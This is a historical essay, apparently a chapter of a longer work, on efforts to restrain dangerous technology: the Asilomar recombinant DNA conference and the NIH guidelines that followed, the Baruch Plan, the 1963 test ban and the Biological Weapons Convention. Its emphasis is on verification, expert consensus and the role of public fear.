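Szilárd's 1939 pact failed because one laboratory refused. The biologists had several advantages over him. Their letter calling for a pause appeared at the same time in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's journal, signed by some of the techniques' inventors. Readers could therefore see who supported it, whereas Joliot-Curie had had to guess who supported Szilárd's pact. The letter also asked for less, since scientists did not have to hide results they already had and could expect a conference early the next year to decide whether the pause should end.

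### Matching the barriers to the risk

The conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. About 150 people from fifteen countries attended, along with reporters. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the research go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to each experiment's estimated risk.

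Containment could be physical, using barriers to keep organisms inside the laboratory, or biological, using host bacteria and DNA carriers (plasmids or viruses) that could barely survive or spread outside it. The statement sorted experiments into four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Example | Physical barriers | Host bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary |
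| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Also no sucking of liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | The safest available |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Also gloves, and air pressure that draws air into the room | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside |
| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Also air locks, showers and treatment of all waste | Tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

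DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, ranked as riskier than DNA from frogs or flies because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers wanted scientists to defer some other experiments altogether, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products.

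The organisers acknowledged that the first estimates of risk would be based partly on intuition. They therefore recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved.

### From guidelines to exemptions

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed rules. Its advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met the day after Asilomar ended, but the guidelines did not appear until June 1976. The guidelines labeled the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and the three grades of host EK1 to EK3. EK1 was a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For the higher grades, biologists altered K-12 so that, for example, it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to send NIH data on how well the altered strains survived.

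By then, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He therefore issued the guidelines before completing an environmental impact statement, although he knew that opponents might sue NIH. The perfect compliance of 1974 was with a pause of seven months, so it doesn't show that scientists would have held back voluntarily for years.

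Fredrickson writes that within six months it was clear the guidelines needed revision. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded in June 1977 that this was unlikely. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and they were not revised until December 1978.

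The revised version did include such a procedure, and the rules then loosened quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) records that NIH lowered the requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies. That year Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties. The advisory committee, which now included lawyers, ethicists and other non-biologists, eventually voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

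### Did the precautions work?

The scientists issued their warning without quite predicting a disaster. Berg told Grace that most members of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. A prediction of disaster would have been wrong. By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and no one had demonstrated a hazard.

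Scientists still disagree about whether they should have known at the time that the risk was smaller than they feared. In September 1974 Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg that bacteria in the gut must be picking up foreign DNA all the time, so any combinations with an advantage in nature would already be widespread. Later research confirmed that microbes constantly take up foreign DNA, but Davis had no measurements to support his argument in 1974. The pause seems reasonable given what people knew then. Fredrickson's account suggests that scientists could have learned more, and relaxed sooner, if they had involved infection specialists from the start. Still, an accident is possible. The geneticist George Church reminded Grace of a mousepox virus that became more dangerous when scientists altered it, though they had expected it to become milder.

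The effort reached its intermediate goals. Scientists observed the pause and agreed on recommendations at the conference, biologists developed weakened hosts, and laboratories followed the guidelines. The feared harm did not occur, but that can't be credited to the precautions, because there was almost no danger to begin with.

The guidelines probably did improve ordinary laboratory safety. The new techniques had attracted biochemists with little training in handling microbes, some of whom poured live cultures down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural pathogens. But James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it, recalled that the rules delayed his laboratory's experiments by a couple of years.

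### If the danger had been real

Grace also asks how much the precautions would have helped against truly dangerous organisms. In her imagined laboratory, where organisms escape monthly, halving the number of escapes delays the end of civilisation by only a month. To extend her arithmetic to larger reductions, suppose that escapes happen at random, once a month on average, and that any escape would start an outbreak that ends civilisation.

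| Escapes after precautions | Average wait for the outbreak | Chance of getting through one year |
|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1 month | About 1 in 160,000 |
| Half as many | 2 months | About 1 in 400 |
| A hundredth as many | 8 years | 89 percent |
| A ten-thousandth as many | 830 years | 99.9 percent |

Gloves and better habits might halve the number of escapes, but that would be nearly useless, because real protection would have needed a reduction of a hundredfold or much more. Asilomar's organisers expected the weakened hosts to provide it, writing that they could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

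The hosts were hardier than the biologists believed. Biologists usually disabled a strain by removing a gene it needed to make some nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. But ordinary *E. coli* in guts and sewers still make that nutrient and release it when they break open. Decades later, Church and his colleagues broke open wild bacteria next to disabled ones, and the disabled ones survived. Grace doesn't estimate how much this weakened containment. She suggests investigating how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after Asilomar to find out how well containment worked.

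If the experiments had looked more dangerous, the scientists could have moved many of them to a stricter level or added them to the deferred class. It is less clear that they would have shut down a large part of their own field on a suspicion. Some thought any restriction on research was wrong in principle. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Grace points out that if this were only because scientists knew more about their own experiments, they should have been able to settle the matter quickly by talking. Pollack, who raised the first alarm, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake.

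### Why the scientists agreed

The people who took part give several reasons for the agreement. The organisers were highly respected in the field, and three of the five went on to win Nobel Prizes, Baltimore later that same year. The field was also small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thinks made a voluntary consensus easier. Berg believed the programme helped because mixing new science with the discussion of risk kept people from getting bored. He also valued the reporters, whose presence made it hard to call the meeting secretive.

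Another reason was fear of the courts and the government. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their organisms hurt someone. He told them that courts tend to respect expert groups that regulate themselves (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Berg recalled that some of the scientists "blanched". Sydney Brenner, another organiser, had warned repeatedly that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. The organisers had expected to lose a vote and planned not to hold one. The participants insisted on voting, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the statement.

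After 1976, scientists kept to the guidelines because they could lose their NIH grants if they broke them. Companies were not bound by the guidelines but followed them anyway, and Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities. The companies had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

Critics see some of the same facts as evidence of self-interest. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace cites, complained that the conference considered only experiments the participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial use and misuse. The organisers invited few specialists in public health or the environment. Some leading scientists also disliked the process. Boyer thought it self-serving, and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with him, said that people with contrary views were afraid to speak. *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*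 (2025), by the campaign group GMWatch, quotes Baltimore in 1974 describing the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses".

Another historian, Susan Wright, goes further in a passage quoted by Peterson. She calls it a myth that scientists under competitive pressure can set strict enough controls on their own work, and says that NIH dismantled the rules without adequate knowledge of the hazards. The safety record since then counts against her second claim. It does little to answer the first, because the same people would have been judging the danger if it had been real. NIH's advisers later refused to make the rules voluntary when Baltimore himself proposed it, which suggests that a broader committee can resist pressure from the field.

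The conference's omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. Berg and Baltimore said that scientists had no control over germ warfare, and that keeping to scientific questions made agreement possible. One working group nevertheless called for a treaty against military use. In 1982 NIH's advisers declined to add a ban to the guidelines because they thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer weapons. Leaving out deliberate misuse had helped the conference reach agreement on accidents, but misuse proved a greater danger than accidents, which turned out to be a minor one.

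### Public fear in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In June 1976 people in Cambridge learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, called hearings at city hall. Cambridge Day (2026) recounts his fear that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", while protesters outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations.

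Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause. It covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended the pause and asked a board of seven residents to study the question. They included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony, with eminent scientists on both sides, and agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions.

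The Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed nine to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for it. The ordinance required weakened hosts for all P3 work and banned anything more hazardous. Laboratories had to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in workers' intestines. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

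Public fear began with the experts in this case. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. Their fear led to an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines bound only scientists with federal money. The city didn't ban the research, probably in part because the residents' board had months to hear evidence. The rules didn't drive the industry away either. Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1983, and the city's environmental health director says the established system of oversight was part of the attraction. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

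Fear had less effect in Washington, where members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* explains that Harvard had lobbied for federal standards largely because of its trouble with the city of Cambridge. Fredrickson writes that legislators lost interest after scientists protested against the bills, while Berg credits the prospect of profitable products. The threat of a law had still helped to persuade the scientists to regulate themselves.

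### A danger already at hand

The lead time was very short, since the scientists already knew how to do even the deferred experiments. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they had enough to do with the immediate ones. Berg later wrote that other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable". Singer thought it was a waste of time to predict when particular scientific advances would come.

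Some statements from the conference did concern later developments, such as industrial production. But industrial production was not far off, since human insulin made by altered bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980.

Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for recombinant DNA, and Baltimore knew of nobody who had foreseen the new method. Earlier experience, none of it specific to this risk, may have made biologists quicker to worry. A previous conference at Asilomar had discussed the hazards of natural tumour viruses, several of the scientists knew people who worked on the ethics of genetics, and many biologists remembered what physicists had done in the war.

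Asilomar therefore shows that respected scientists can organise a brief pause and write workable rules when a danger seems close and they control the experiments. We can't infer from it whether they would do the same for a danger fifteen years away. The rules lasted much longer than the scare, and NIH's committee went on to oversee gene therapy, but the people who created them were not trying to solve the problems of the 1990s.

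### Attempts to repeat it

Berg came to doubt that the method would work again. In a 2001 essay, excerpted by Peterson, he wrote that in 1975 the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. He thought later disputes involved money, religion and deeply held values, which a meeting of experts could not resolve. Also in 2001, the ethicists Alexander Capron and Renie Schapiro argued that so many geneticists now had commercial ties that the public would suspect their motives, whatever they recommended.

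Later attempts have had mixed results. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), the law professor Hank Greely describes a 2010 meeting at Asilomar where nearly 200 experts discussed deliberately altering the climate. It produced five broad recommendations and, as far as he could tell, no call for a moratorium. The American government, not the scientists, imposed the 2014 pause in funding for experiments that might make viruses more dangerous. Greely thought there were too few examples to judge the Asilomar method.

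The closest imitation concerned heritable changes to the human genome. A 2015 letter called for scientists to hold back while they discussed the matter. Baltimore and Berg were the first two names on it, according to Gizmodo Australia. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. Although most of the field had held back, one scientist was enough to break the restraint, as one laboratory had been in 1939.

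In February 2025 more than 300 people, including scientists, ethicists, artists, regulators and students, met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. They discussed weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that some participants were frustrated by the lack of progress. The participants did not agree on a joint statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) describes 27 separate appeals, each of which needed support from only a tenth of those attending. GMWatch reports that, despite the wider guest list, 49 organisations signed a statement rejecting the event as a closed meeting of people who stood to gain.

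Biotechnology had also become harder to contain. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by one of the 2025 organisers, observes that the 1975 approach equated safety with keeping organisms in the laboratory, which makes little sense for a crop or microbe intended for release. Containment makes even less sense for information. Rice University gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Within a month, a user had put the missing data back and published the result.

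The scientists of 1975 also had a practical reason to reach agreement. Their experiments were already on hold, and agreeing on a set of rules was the way to restart them. Watson remembered being depressed because he could not see when he would be able to begin. Their successors in 2025 were not under a pause, so participants who disliked a proposal could leave without agreeing to it and continue their work.

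## Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons

The biologists of 1974 could stop their experiments themselves. Giving up a weapon is harder for a government, because it needs to know that its rivals have given it up too. Each time governments tried to control nuclear or biological weapons by treaty, they therefore argued about verification, meaning checks by others that a party is keeping to the agreement. Three of these attempts had very different results. The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under an international authority failed. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 drove most nuclear tests underground. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

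### Bohr's appeals

Niels Bohr, who had doubted in 1939 that a bomb was feasible, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned that the Americans and British were well on the way to building one. He came to believe that they should talk to the Soviet Union before they finished it. He wrote to Churchill in May 1944 (the Nuclear Museum reproduces the letter) and met Roosevelt in August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from his memoranda to the American government.

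Bohr argued that the American lead could not last and might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". To prevent a secret arms race, countries would have to open their industries and even their military preparations to one another, which none would do without a guarantee of its safety. He wanted the Allies to raise the matter early, because an offer made after the bomb was ready would look like coercion. At first they would only need to ask what each country might concede, and the answers would help them judge who was sincere.

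*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr said little about how control would work in practice. Roosevelt and Churchill never reached that question. The *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1944) records their decision in September 1944 to keep the bomb secret and have Bohr investigated.

We can't know whether an early approach would have changed Stalin's mind. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since 1941, so the Allies would have given away less than Churchill feared. For the same reason, Stalin might not have been very impressed by their candour.

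### An authority that would own the mines

After Hiroshima, governments took up the idea quickly. In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and three others were business executives. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, taught them the physics and shaped most of the plan, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

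In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues describe first trying to design an inspection system and giving up. Making reactor fuel and making bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind lawful work. Watching a single uranium separation plant would take about 300 people. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own could not recognise a factory based on a principle they had never heard of.

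The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority should itself carry out everything dangerous and leave the rest to individual countries.

| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium |
| Separating uranium and making plutonium | The Authority | These plants produce the explosive material |
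| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | It had to learn of new dangers before anyone else |
| Small research reactors and radioactive materials for medicine and industry | Countries, under licence | They yield too little material for a bomb |
| Power reactors | Countries, under licence | They would run on fuel treated to make it hard to use in bombs |

This made cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whereas if countries may mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to discover where the ore is going. The consultants also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized what was on their territory, none would have a large advantage.

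The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that revealing just the facts needed to discuss the plan might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The consultants didn't say when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the ones it already had.

They also relied on a doubtful technical fix, hoping to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element so that the fuel would not explode. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this did not work out, and that other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out. The consultants themselves had acknowledged that a country with enough skill could reverse the treatment.

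### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also demanded that no member of the Security Council be able to veto that punishment. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

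The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change, but Zaidi and Dafoe find two more. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, and he wanted a survey of the world's uranium at the start, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States still had its bombs and most of its secrets. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

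The argument over the veto was probably a distraction. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own laws. They would discuss how to check compliance only later. The United States would have had to disarm before it could find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

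The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. That autumn, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet proposal for not covering control, Molotov suggested adding international inspection to it, and Stalin agreed. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up.

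### Why backing and alarm were not enough

International control had stronger expert backing than anything Szilárd had attempted. Physicists who had built the bomb designed the scheme, toured the country to explain it and lobbied for it in Washington. The public was also alarmed. The scheme still failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that its failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

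The most fundamental problem was that inspections thorough enough to assure the Americans that there was no secret Soviet programme would also reveal where to aim in an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a trade-off between transparency and security, and can't imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both sides in 1946. The order of the stages created a similar problem, since whichever country gave something up first was exposed until the other followed.

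American leaders were also less committed than their proposals suggested. Many thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe once most of the army had gone home, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told them that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Scientists had warned that it would have a bomb within a few years, but Groves controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as uninformed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy also misled military planners, who in January 1946 drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs. The country had about seven at the end of that year.

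The scientists had access to officials but did not make the decisions. They could not prevent Baruch's appointment, and they spent much of 1946 in a separate fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American nuclear programme. George Kennan, an American diplomat, reported that they were as politically innocent as small children.

Public fear worked both for and against international control of the bomb. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have one. In October, 67 percent wanted the leading countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 percent supported control by the UN Security Council. When newspapers revealed in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic secrets, people began to fear the Soviet Union as well as the bomb, and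 support for sharing control fell. Some writers went on to demand force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the plan. They can imagine it succeeding only if something much larger had been different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or both countries had been equally strong. They also caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They therefore recommend learning from how people reasoned and reacted rather than from the fact that the plan failed. Their caution is sensible, but it also applies to their own verdict, because one case can't show that several causes were each sufficient. The evidence about Stalin is the strongest part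 of their argument, because his refusal alone would have made the plan fail.

Nothing like the Authority exists today. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that countries own themselves, which is close to the arrangement Oppenheimer's group rejected.

### Fallout and children's teeth

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was fifteen megatons (equivalent to fifteen million tons of TNT), though the bomb's designers had expected about six. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests.

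Scientists then found fallout in American children's teeth. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth. In 1958 a group of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey, which eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. A tooth keeps the strontium absorbed while it was forming, so the researchers could compare children born in different years. Their first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s.

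The teeth were the kind of proxy that Grace could not find in the recombinant DNA case. Nobody could point to a particular child fallout had made ill, and scientists disagreed about how many cancers such small doses would cause. But anyone could see that the amount in the teeth was rising, and a ban on open-air tests would bring it down.

Protest grew alongside the measurements. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In an interview published by the oral history archive ADST (2016), the American diplomat Alexander Akalovsky remembered big demonstrations that year, especially in England. Sixty-three percent of Americans in a 1957 Gallup poll favoured stopping tests if every other country did the same.

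### Detecting a test

Many American officials would accept a ban on nuclear tests only if they could catch the Soviet Union breaking it. According to EBSCO, President Eisenhower moved from resisting a ban to supporting one after a nuclear scientist persuaded his administration that it could detect violations. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect them. They proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships to pick up sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and tremors in the ground. Inspectors would visit the site of any suspicious tremor.

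The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating. But the experts had been too optimistic about detecting underground explosions. New American tests in October 1958 produced weaker tremors than expected, so it would be harder to tell small bombs from earthquakes. Physicists also calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. As detection became more doubtful, the Americans wanted more inspections, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

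The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* counts a record 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow at most two or three inspections, but the Americans held out for more. In July 1963 the negotiators in Moscow dropped underground tests from the treaty and agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests everywhere else. Atmospheric tests scatter debris that other countries can collect outside the tester's borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

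### Who deserves the credit

The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the protesters for the treaty. His *Looking Back* describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of the campaign group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Cousins also helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced the talks. History News Network quotes Glenn Seaborg, who then chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, as attributing the treaty to persistent pressure from influential leaders and movements. His agency made and tested the bombs, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence.

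Others emphasise the two governments' own interests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war, and both wanted to reduce the tension. Papers from the National Security Archive show that American officials worried about world opinion, but also about their allies, the Soviet programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. According to the IAEA, Kennedy gave the Senate four political advantages of the treaty, only one of which was freedom from fallout. He also listed thirteen of its limitations.

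The timing suggests that protest alone did not produce the treaty. Campaigners had been marching for five years, yet governments carried out more tests in 1962 than in any earlier year. The United States had already offered a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959 and 1962, and Khrushchev had refused. The treaty became possible when he changed his mind, and the Soviet Union had no independent movement that could have forced him to.

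But the governments' interests don't fully explain why the first agreement was about testing. Without the protests and the strontium measurements, American leaders would have had less reason to keep offering a ban, and Cousins would have had no movement behind him. Protest probably put a test ban on the agenda and kept it there until a frightening crisis made both leaders willing to sign.

### What the treaty left alone

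The treaty covered the tests that worried the public but had little effect on the arms race. The figures below vary slightly depending on how one counts simultaneous explosions. The right-hand column includes American tests from the first seven months of 1963.

| Country | Underground tests up to 1962 | Underground tests from 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89 | 726 |
| Soviet Union | 2 | 494 |
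| Britain | 2 | 22 |

France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Fallout still dropped sharply, because the United States and the Soviet Union had produced most of it. The earlier pause, which had no treaty behind it, had lasted less than three years, so the treaty probably made a real difference.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty also weakened the movement that had demanded it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* observes that pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that many activists were exhausted, thought the danger had passed or turned to the war in Vietnam. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would be "an opening wedge" towards disarmament, but it relieved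 some of the pressure that could have led to further progress.

The ban on atmospheric tests still holds. A treaty against all nuclear tests followed in 1996, with a worldwide monitoring network that has detected every test North Korea has announced. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing again, although his energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

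### A bargain to stop the spread

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped limit their spread, as did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament.

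Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was determined to get it. The 1968 inspections were also less demanding for powerful countries, because they applied mainly to countries without the bomb.

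That bargain is under strain. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. Expert support had contributed to the decision. Some 5,000 scientists had petitioned his predecessor about chemical and biological weapons in 1967, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson pressed the case with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and Meselson's former colleague. The public was more worried about chemical weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army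 proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

Nixon's advisers also doubted that the weapons were very useful. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. If biological weapons became common, they would mainly help poorer countries that could not afford a nuclear programme. Nixon was therefore giving up weapons that his government did not value highly.

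This also explains why the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, had no verification system. A British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. Under the final text, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet negotiators opposed inspections on their territory, and the Americans, who had already renounced the weapons, saw little reason to insist. Inspections would have been difficult in any case, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

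The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people to develop weapons from anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Several former participants have said that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too. Neither side was inspected, so the United States had no agreed way to prove that it was complying.

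### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but Meselson, who had argued for the ban ten years earlier, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. The researchers mapped where the victims had been on one day in April and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, with sick animals further along the same line.

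In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union, probably falsely, of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Because there was no agreed way to investigate, outsiders had trouble telling this charge from the true one.

The full programme became known because two of its leaders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for almost two decades.

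Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention during the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories. Nearly 190 countries now belong to the convention, which has a support office of only a few people. A working group on strengthening the convention met from 2023 to 2025 without producing a verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI to verify compliance. The American government still says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

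### Fear, expertise and verification

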